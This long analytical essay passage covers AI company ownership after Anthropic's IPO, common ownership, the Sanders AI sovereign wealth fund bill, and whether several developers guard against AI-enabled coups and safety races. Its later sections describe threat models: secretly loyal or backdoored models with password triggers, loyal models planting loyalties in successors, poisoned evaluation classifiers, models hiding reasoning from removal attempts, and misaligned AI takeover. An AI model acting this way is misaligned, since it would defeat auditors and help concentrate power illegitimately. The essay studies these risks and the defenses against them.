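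Shareholders can also go to court, but very few investors could meet the ownership requirement for enforcing the trust's agreement, even as a group. Sharma reports that they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, alone or together, and keep it throughout the lawsuit. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold roughly a third of the company in non-voting shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, 10% of the remaining stock would cost around $100 billion.

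Delaware's corporation law offers a cheaper route. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Once such a company is listed on a stock exchange, holders of as little as $2 million of its stock can sue the directors for failing to strike that balance. This is probably the most substantial right the public gained, apart from its claim on profits and its marginal votes. Winning would be difficult, because the same law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Using the right to stop a release would be even harder, since a court would probably hear the case long afterwards.

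The public also gained information. A listed company must publish its accounts and major contracts, from which outsiders can learn a good deal about who has leverage over it. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year. These figures help outsiders judge whether the company could afford to delay a launch by 90 days, a question Sharma wants every AI company's board to ask.

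### Suppliers and sovereign funds as owners

Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and an arm of TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the first five already supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received Class N shares, which carry no votes. The stakes of Anthropic's two main cloud suppliers, Amazon and Google, are also made up of Class N shares, and after the sale they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company.

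The suppliers' leverage comes from contracts. Some specify when Anthropic can draw financing or which deliveries trigger a payment, while others determine what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent.

The sale removed some of these conditions. Google had offered Anthropic a further $20 billion, and AMD had committed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as its chips reached certain milestones. At the closing, Google paid $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion in cash, which converted half of each commitment into money that Anthropic can spend freely. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after costs. The new shareholders have very little control over Anthropic, but their money may have made it more independent, because it can now refuse a supplier's or investor's demand more easily than it could a month earlier.

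Governments already own shares in AI companies. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took part. MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. None of these investments came with a known right to appoint directors. But in a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the prospect of further investment would give Gulf governments some "soft power" over the company and make their requests harder to resist. A developer that has to raise money every year has to consider what potential investors want, even if its existing investors have no vote. This pressure should weaken as Anthropic's revenue grows, and the share sale has probably reduced it too.

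### When the same investors own the rivals

MGX's investments raise a further problem for diversification, which is common ownership, where the same investors hold shares in several competitors. Suppose that developer A could cut its prices and gain $1 billion in profit, at a cost of $3 billion to developer B. An investor with 10% of A alone would gain $100 million and want the price cut, but one with 10% of each would lose $200 million and prefer that A keep its prices unchanged. Adding shareholders of the second kind makes ownership wider but reduces the number of independent interests.

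Economists measure this effect by the weight that A's managers give to B's profits. Let *aᵢ* be investor *i*'s share of A's profits, *bᵢ* the same investor's share of B's profits, and *cᵢ* the influence this investor has over A's decisions. If managers serve their investors in proportion to that influence, the weight is

*w* = Σ*cᵢbᵢ* / Σ*cᵢaᵢ*.

A weight of 0 means A ignores B's profits, as a normal competitor would, and a weight of 1 means A values B's profits as much as its own, as if the two had merged.

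In one example, a fund owns 20% of both companies, a founder owns 20% of A only, and thousands of small investors own the rest. If influence is proportional to shares, the small investors add almost nothing to either sum, because each one's influence is tiny. The weight is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, so A's managers would count each dollar of B's profit as 50 cents. If small investors also held the founder's 20%, the weight would rise to 1. If the founder controlled A completely through special shares, the weight would fall to 0.

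The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared American air routes over time and estimated that common ownership raised ticket prices by 3–7%. They also studied a merger of two large fund managers, BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons largely unrelated to ticket prices. Prices rose more on routes where the merger increased common ownership more.

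Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The earlier study's measure combines ownership data with the airlines' market shares on each route. They found that the market shares, not the ownership data, produced the correlation with prices. This is a serious objection, because prices and market shares influence each other for many reasons unrelated to who owns the airlines.

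Researchers also dispute how common ownership would affect competition. The manager of an index fund, which buys shares in every large company in the market, rarely tells an airline what to charge. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, 2023) finds that executives' pay depends less on their own company's performance where common ownership is higher, which would weaken their motive to compete for customers. Common ownership could therefore plausibly affect prices without any instructions from the funds, but the size of the effect remains unsettled. There is no comparable study of frontier AI developers, whose market is only a few years old.

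AI companies have many of the same owners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Anyone with a pension in an S&P 500 fund owns part of all eight. Funds that track the whole American market will also buy Anthropic.

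For now, the founders' extra votes limit what these funds can do, as in the case where the weight fell to zero. Abolishing those extra votes, as reformers who want one vote per share propose, would take control from a few individuals, but it would give the largest blocks of votes to fund managers who own shares in most of the rival companies.

The suppliers' stakes are a more direct concern because Google both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. If Google's models win business that would have earned Anthropic $100 in profit, Google's stake in Anthropic loses $13.40 of value. Google still has a strong incentive to compete, but a weaker one than a rival with no stake would have. Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties fall far short of merging the companies, but they mean that the frontier has somewhat fewer separate interests than developers.

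Common ownership may also have a benefit, because an investor who owns shares in every developer gains little when one of them cuts its safety testing to release a model a month before the others. It is uncertain whether such investors would use their influence to slow a race, and most of them currently have few votes.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would make the American public the largest common owner of AI companies. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), a company that later issued new shares, even to pay its staff, would have to give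 the government half of those too.

The tax would reach well beyond the frontier developers. *An End to AI Competition*, by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, lists data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics among the activities the tax covers. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received a stake only in the AI part. The separation alone would be a large upheaval for Google or Meta, because their models, advertising systems and data centres are closely intertwined.

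The stock would go into a fund under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them. The president would have to choose from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that harm the public and support policies that help it. The government would also receive board representation, according to the Congressional Research Service.

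Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each person in the United States. The fund could not sell its stock, so he expects the money to come from the companies' dividends. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share, so to give the fund $350 billion the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion in total, half of it to their other shareholders. That is more than the Congressional Research Service expects AI-related investment in the United States to be in 2026, which is close to $600 billion. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders announced the bill. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money on shares it had not bought.

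The dividend could also make it harder for the commission to slow AI down, which Sanders wants the public to be able to do. Stopping a profitable model would reduce payments that households had come to expect, and voters might punish the politicians who appointed the commission. A fund that held the stock only for its votes would not face this conflict, though it would presumably be less popular.

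### How many votes would half the stock carry?

A 50% stake may not carry 50% of the votes. In the case of the founder whose 15% of the shares carry ten votes each, the fund would have only 30% of the votes if the company paid the tax by issuing one-vote shares until the fund owned half of its stock. The founder would have 45% and everyone else 25%, so the fund would need allies to block anything. If the fund instead received half of the founder's ten-vote shares and half of everyone else's, it would have exactly 50% of the votes, enough to defeat an ordinary resolution, which needs a majority, but not to pass one alone.

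A reliable veto for the commission would be harder to secure at Anthropic. If the fund received only Class A shares, the founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote and the trust would still elect four directors. According to the American Action Forum, the bill would override company bylaws on how new shares are issued. To secure that veto, the bill would also have to override the special shares or guarantee enough board seats.

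Board seats matter more than shareholder votes for most of the decisions that worry Sanders. Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but they don't vote on whether to train or release a model. A commission could influence a release only if its directors could bring the question before the board and win. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive currently makes that decision in most cases, so the commission would also need to change the companies' internal rules.

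### Would the commission check power or concentrate it?

Supporters can fairly point out that the public has no comparable power today. Four founders or groups of founders and two small bodies choose the directors of the leading American developers, and voters cannot remove any of them. Sanders told reporters that the commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public, which we do not have right now", and that people should have "the ability to stand up and say no". An elected president and Senate would appoint the commissioners, and Congress would limit whom they could choose. If a founder wanted to use a frontier model to gain political power, a director from outside the company could at least find out and object.

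The same design would make the fund a shareholder in every leading American AI company. Today a president who wanted all the developers to remove a safeguard or build a surveillance system would have to persuade or compel each one separately. With the fund, a president with four loyal commissioners could press all of them through their boards. The federal government already has considerable power over these companies, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But such an order is visible and a company can challenge it in court, whereas a private request from a director who represents the largest shareholder may leave no public record.

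How serious this danger is depends on how independent the commissioners would be. Congress's list would probably exclude the most obviously partisan candidates, and the Senate could reject others, but neither safeguard helps much if the president can dismiss commissioners at will. In March 2025 President Donald Trump removed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for specific causes. A supporter of the bill could reply that commissioners at least need Senate confirmation, while a founder such as Zuckerberg needs no one's approval. That is a good reason to prefer the commission to a single founder at any one company, but a weaker reason to prefer one commission to five companies whose leaders disagree with one another.

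The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to public stakes of any kind. Once the government owns parts of private companies, it argues, "the remaining fight is only over which party gets to exercise the power". It criticises Trump's stakes in semiconductor, steel and mining companies on the same grounds. This argument is strongest against stakes with voting rights and weak against a fund that only collects dividends.

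The bill might also reduce the number of developers. If it applied to companies that crossed the $200 million threshold later, a growing challenger would have to give up half its stock just as it began to compete seriously. Google could absorb that loss more easily than a start-up that pays its researchers in shares. Courts might block the bill before this happened, since the Congressional Research Service expects companies or their shareholders could challenge its constitutionality. Roll Call considers it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

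### Public stakes without control

Most of the competing proposals would share the profits and leave the decisions to the companies. Altman told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that he could not support 50%. Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies to pay for a basic income, or investment accounts for everyone, neither of which would give the public votes. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into a charitable Public Benefit Fund. The fund holds Class N shares, so it can make large donations but has no say in the company's general decisions.

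Trump has spoken of giving "pieces" of the companies to the American public, which would become "a partner". By July 2026 the White House had published no details, and Munis describes a disagreement among Trump's advisers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the equity into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Bessent's plan would spread the legal claim to the equity across millions of children. Someone would still have to vote the shares for them, and a single manager for all the accounts could have as much influence as Sanders's commission.

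The Trump administration's earlier deals show that a government can have a financial interest in a company with little control over it, and vice versa. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel and agreed to have no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. Two months before, it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which has no claim on profits but lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in each AI developer could therefore let the government veto, say, the removal of safety testing, without a 50% tax or a role in the company's other business. The same government would still have power over every company, but over far fewer decisions.

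Sanders cites Alaska's and Norway's funds as precedents, but his fund would work differently from both. Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue in many companies and pays residents a yearly dividend. Norway's fund helps finance the government's budget. It votes its shares, but it may not own more than 10% of the voting stock in any listed company. Both funds can sell their shares in a company because of its conduct. Sanders's fund would own half of each company and could not sell its shares, so it could influence the companies only by voting.

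Stanciuc reported a July 2026 poll with 69% in favour, which suggests that most Americans like the general idea. But that single figure doesn't separate people who want the dividend from people who want the veto. Someone could happily accept $1,000 a year and still distrust a commission nominated by a president they voted against.

The two aims can also be separated in practice. The dividend requires only non-voting shares. The veto could be split among several funds appointed by different authorities, each holding stock in only one or two developers. Sweden did something similar in 2001, when it divided its national pension reserves among several funds, partly to keep any one of them from becoming too powerful in Swedish companies. A president who wanted to direct every developer would then have to gain control of each fund, and the public would still have representatives on the boards.

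## Do several independent developers guard against a seizure of power?

Dividing a public stake among several funds makes it harder for one president to direct every AI developer, but only if there are several developers. Some researchers think having several developers is itself a safeguard. If the leaders of one company tried to use its models to take over a government, people at competing companies would have the expertise to notice and a reason to speak up. But each additional developer also has leaders who could try the same thing.

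### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup currently needs soldiers to follow the plotters' orders, officials to keep the government running, and workers to stay at their jobs. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters.

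The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace people with AI systems that obey one person. A head of state with autonomous drones would not have to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd, and could use loyal AI in the civil service to expand surveillance and censorship. A general strike would also lose much of its force if AI could do the strikers' work.

Plotters could also hide a loyalty inside systems that other people trust. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 follow-up, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The loyalty might activate only when the model receives a password, or it might affect any conversation in which the model could help its beneficiary. Once AI does most of a developer's research, a chief executive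 wouldn't need to plant the loyalty in every system, because a loyal model could build it into its successor, and each successor into the next, eventually including models that run military equipment.

A few people might also keep the strongest models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model before its release. They could use it to plan a takeover, hack into military systems or design weapons without employing anyone who might report them. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

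Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate the danger with a story set in 2030. The US government merges frontier development into "Project Prometheus", whose director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them plant a loyalty to himself in every later model. The military then adopts drones and communication networks that run on these models, and no outside organisation can find the loyalty because the project is so far ahead. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, the director's robots surround the White House. A capable competitor could have helped with the security testing before the military adopted the models, though the story is not evidence that such a seizure is likely.

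A gradual seizure of power would be harder for competitors to interrupt than a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) considers gradual consolidation by people already in office "probably more plausible" than a classic coup. Officials would still sign decisions, but AI infrastructure would determine their options. Much of this could happen legally and in public, so there might be no secret for a competitor to expose. A warning could matter much more in a coup, because soldiers are more likely to obey plotters who seem to be in control and to have support. If a competitor exposes the plot early, units that might otherwise have joined could refuse.

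### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar compared a single Western AGI project with several in an earlier essay for Forethought. They count development as a single project only if one organisation does all the pre-training, so a government that licensed several developers' training runs would not have centralised them. They mostly equate "Western" with American because they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to compete.

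They expect a single project to concentrate power partly by removing the outsiders best able to recognise wrongdoing. A government inspector can read a developer's account of a training run, but someone who trains frontier models is more likely to notice if it makes no sense. A competitor also has a commercial motive to publicise what it finds.

The rest of the world would probably also have weaker AI under a single project, which could sell an inferior model at a high price and keep its best one for its own use. When several developers compete, one that withholds its best model loses customers to another that sells a comparable one.

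A single project would also be closer to the government, because the president can pay much more attention to one project than to six. Forethought expects that it would gain access to more of the state's resources, and that the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, though they call the overall question "very unclear". They also think that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if, for example, someone finds a robust way to limit a single project's power.

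*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features that would guard against a seizure of power. One would require the project's board to set firm limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, and to increase oversight as those systems speed up the research. A board that enforced such limits could have stopped the director of Prometheus when he began to replace his staff.

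One suggestion in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's essay is to limit the central project to pre-training, safety testing and the further training these require, and to let more than five companies adapt its models and sell access to them. This would spread commercial power widely but do less to guard against secret loyalties, because all the companies would start from the same weights and could inherit the same one.

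Forethought mainly objects to these designs because checks on a single project are policies, which its leaders could abandon once they had enough power. Competitors are harder to abolish. But competition can also weaken checks, since a chief executive who wants to skip an audit can argue that a rival is about to overtake the company.

### Is AI takeover the greater danger?

The comparison changes if AI itself is more likely to seize power than any human plotter. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those its developers intended) below 10%. They acknowledge that many others put it higher and that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Several readers thought this was the weakest part of the argument.

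One of them compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn that contains some catastrophic ones. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes human control, and the other projects cannot repair the damage, moving from one project to five raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

Davidson replied that one good project might also rescue the others by finding an alignment method they could copy, or by showing convincingly that standard training methods produce AI that seeks power. The critic doubted that companies would share valuable methods with competitors. By a later exchange, both had become less confident that customers would punish a developer for releasing models that lie. One co-author, apparently Davidson, also said he had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one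 or six.

A reply to *AI-enabled coups* took the objection further. It assumed that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, that an AI takeover would destroy all of it, and that a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover by ending the race. On these assumptions, anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover at 20% should prefer the human takeover, because a certain loss of 10% is smaller than an expected loss of 20%.

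A response in the same discussion disputed the assumption that the two risks are unrelated. If AI systems seize a country on someone's behalf and then hand over power as instructed, they were probably well aligned already. Successful coups would therefore happen mostly where AI takeover was unlikely, and preventing a coup in those cases would not expose humanity to a 20% risk. Plotters would also have to let AI act with little human supervision, because most people would oppose them, and this would give a misaligned system a chance to take power for itself. Davidson has separately argued that rule by one person might be even worse than AI takeover.

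This response seems strong enough to justify trying to prevent coups, but it supports less strongly the claim that more developers are better. An audit for hidden goals helps against both dangers, whereas a fifth developer may help against coups but also increase the chance of AI takeover. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 30% could accept everything in the coup report and still prefer a single, well-supervised project.

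### Counting plotters and watchers

Having more developers could make a human seizure of power more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if several people have access to AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Whether more developers help depends on how often they expose one another's plots.

Suppose there are *n* developers. Each has a probability *p* of producing a plot that will succeed unless someone exposes it, and each of the other developers has a probability *q* of exposing it. If they act independently, the risk that a plot succeeds is approximately

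*np*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 2%, the risk from a single project is 2%, because there are no outside developers to watch it. With five developers, if each outsider has a 30% chance of exposing a given plot, all four miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The total risk is then 5 × 2% × 24%, or about 2.4%, which is slightly higher than with a single project. If each outsider's chance of exposing the plot is 50%, all four miss it only about 6% of the time, and the total risk falls to about 0.6%. These inputs are invented, so the results only illustrate how the risk changes with the assumptions.

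| Developers | Each outsider has a 30% chance of exposing a plot | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 50% chance, but all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 7.0% |

If the chance of exposure, *q*, is 30%, the risk rises until there are three developers and is lower than with a single project only once there are seven. In general, adding a developer to *n* existing ones reduces the risk only if *q* is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). A second developer therefore reduces the risk only if *q* is above 50%, and a sixth only if *q* is above about 17%. Five developers are safer than one if *q* is above about 33%.

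This makes the preference for two projects over both one and six look odd, because if a second developer reduces the risk of a coup, a sixth should reduce it further. The preference makes sense if the objection to six projects is that they would race. Preferring two projects to one is also easier to defend if a single project would be more dangerous than either of the two. Davidson and Hadshar think it would be, because it would have more power and closer ties to the state. If those advantages doubled its chance of producing a plot from 2% to 4%, two developers would be safer even if a plot had only a 30% chance of being exposed, because their combined risk would be 2.8%.

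In the last column of the table, the outsiders are no longer assumed to be independent. If they all rely on the same test for hidden loyalties, they all find the loyalty or all miss it, so four outsiders are no more likely to find it than one. Five developers then produce a risk of about 5%, two and a half times that of a single project.

Even a small chance that all the outsiders fail together can erase the advantage of having several developers. Suppose that each outsider has an independent 50% chance of exposing a plot, but that 15% of the time something silences all four at once. The risk with five developers is then 5 × 2% × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.0625), or about 2%, the same as with a single project. Adding more developers would not help, because the same thing could silence them too.

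Differences in capability also change the result. If one developer is well ahead, perhaps only its plot could succeed, and the risk with four outsiders at 30% falls to 2% × 24%, or about 0.5%. But if the lead is so large that the others cannot understand the leader's models, the risk returns to 2%. The safest competitors would be close enough to the leader to find hidden loyalties in its models but too weak to seize power themselves. This balance might not last long. *AI-enabled coups* warns that the leading project could pull far ahead once AI surpasses human experts at AI research.

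Having several developers therefore guards against a seizure of power only if they remain roughly comparable in capability, have some way to inspect one another's models, and do not all answer to the same person.

### What a competitor could inspect

Outsiders can sometimes notice a loyalty just by using a model. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model could identify xAI as its developer. Someone plotting to seize power would presumably hide a loyalty much more carefully.

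Experiments suggest that questioning a model is a poor way to find behaviours planted in it. *Conflict of Interest*, by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed, and the models hid their reasoning instead. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

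The *Research Agenda* reports a test closer to the coup scenario. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow secret loyalties into open-weight Qwen models, which favoured the chosen beneficiary under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic access, but without the weights, could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

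A competing developer normally has the same kind of access as the auditors who failed. It can buy access to a rival's public model, but it cannot see the weights or training data, or question a model that the rival keeps for internal use. An exposure rate of 50% therefore looks optimistic at present. Giving competitors deeper access would raise the rate, but companies would be reluctant to reveal their methods, and each new inspector would add to the risk of theft.

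Better tests would also help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. Shared exercises like this could make every developer better at finding secret loyalties, but if they all use the same method, they may also miss the same loyalties.

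Plotters could even corrupt the tools used to evaluate AI systems. The *Research Agenda* cites research in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to give a model that screens for harmful content a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal activates. It advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get evaluation tools separately from the systems they evaluate. A government would gain little from having several suppliers if each one tested its own models.

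The 2026 conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is hopeful about technical defences, because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary and auditors can test whether a model favours likely beneficiaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* emphasises preventing anyone from secretly altering a model's weights, training data or training infrastructure. A single project could use both methods, so they strengthen the case for several developers only to the extent that competitors apply them more rigorously or more honestly than the project's own staff would.

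### Who could silence all of them?

A chief executive who plans to seize power has reason to fear competitors, who would gain customers by exposing the plan. But if the president is the one planning it, he or she may be able to silence these companies, because the government could send every American developer an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

The government can also apply pressure less visibly. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier developers worth up to $200 million each. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company may bias its models without any demand from the president if it thinks this will help it win contracts or get faster approval.

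Dillingham and colleagues worry most about who looks for such biases. Federal agencies have good reasons to look for a model's loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president they serve. They say that every institution currently in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. This overlooks the European Commission's powers under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't cover systems used solely for military purposes, and those systems would matter most in a coup.

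Having several developers can even make it easier for a president to seize power. Suppose a president wants a secretly loyal model for the army and needs only one developer to build it, and each developer has an independent 50% chance of refusing. A single developer would block the plan half the time, but five would all refuse only one time in 32. However, with five developers, any that refused would know about the request and could reveal it. They may stay quiet if they depend on the president for licences and contracts.

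Courts might protect a company that speaks out, but recent experience isn't very reassuring. Dillingham and colleagues recall that the Biden administration pressured social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. Separate ownership did not prevent one administration from pressuring several companies.

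Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create a technical team outside the executive branch, legally authorized to test the models that government offices use and report the results to Congress. In the meantime, independent researchers could audit commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as the public. Companies might welcome this, because a developer under pressure to build a secret loyalty into a model could answer that auditors would find it. That answer is convincing only if the auditors have the model's weights and training data. Until someone outside the president's command has that access, having several American developers protects better against a rogue chief executive at one of them than against a president.

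## Do more developers make the race more dangerous?

Competitors can expose a chief executive who plans to seize power, but they also give every developer a reason to hurry. If safety work takes time, a developer that does more of it may lose to one that does less. Researchers have modelled this trade-off since at least 2013, and in most of their models an extra developer raises the risk of disaster. The size of the increase varies between models, and under one set of assumptions an extra developer lowers the risk.

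### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

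Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, this lets the weakest possible team catch the strongest, but if µ is 5, it closes only a fifth of the gap.

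If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

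*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if µ is at least *en*. Below that point, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). It rises with *n* because a team in a large field would rarely have won anyway, so its own carelessness seldom costs it a victory.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not the others'. More capable teams take more care, but still end up with higher scores, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability *x* therefore wins with probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. If *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a small cut in safety takes the team past rivals who are up to ε/(1 − *s*′) more capable. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

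*se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), so *s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Each team now takes less care as *n* grows, but a disaster also requires a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still. That is unlikely in a large field. When µ is high enough, this second effect is stronger, and extra teams make the race safer.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It prefers to let the leader win if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/*e*. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together (the average margin is µ/(*n* + 1)), so the leader must choose a lower safety level to stay ahead.

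The table gives the risk of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, since they publish test scores and sell their models to anyone who wants to compare them. The match is imperfect because they keep their unreleased models private. But extra teams help only when each team knows almost nothing about the others, and companies that hire each other's researchers know more than that.

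In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, and each team chooses its precautions once. A real developer can cause a disaster without leading the race, and it can change its safety policy in response to a rival's actions.

### One careless developer is enough

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a safe team needs *W* rounds to reach a prize, while an unsafe team works *v* times as fast but loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, teams tend to imitate whichever strategy has earned more.

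When the prize is close and large, a group that is entirely unsafe finishes *v* times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. The group does better if everyone is safe, provided that *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*. This condition doesn't depend on the number of teams. The condition for safe behaviour to spread by imitation does:

*p* > 1 − 1/(*nHₙv*), where *Hₙ* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*.

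This is because safe teams share the prize only if every team is safe. If only one team is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, two teams drift towards unsafe development, against their common interest, when *p* is between 33% and 78%. With five teams, the range widens to between 33% and 94%.

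This model includes only the teams' own gains and losses, so below 33%, unsafe development counts as the better outcome. Ignoring everyone else might be reasonable for a product that could fail and bankrupt its maker, but not for an accident that kills people who had no stake in the race. Society would therefore want to intervene over a wider range than the model implies.

### What does each extra developer add?

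Adding a developer might also change how the industry divides its resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry that divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects racing to leave it worse off. But the paper also finds that "cautious public entry" can help in some environments, so a new public developer could reduce the risk if it put safety ahead of winning.

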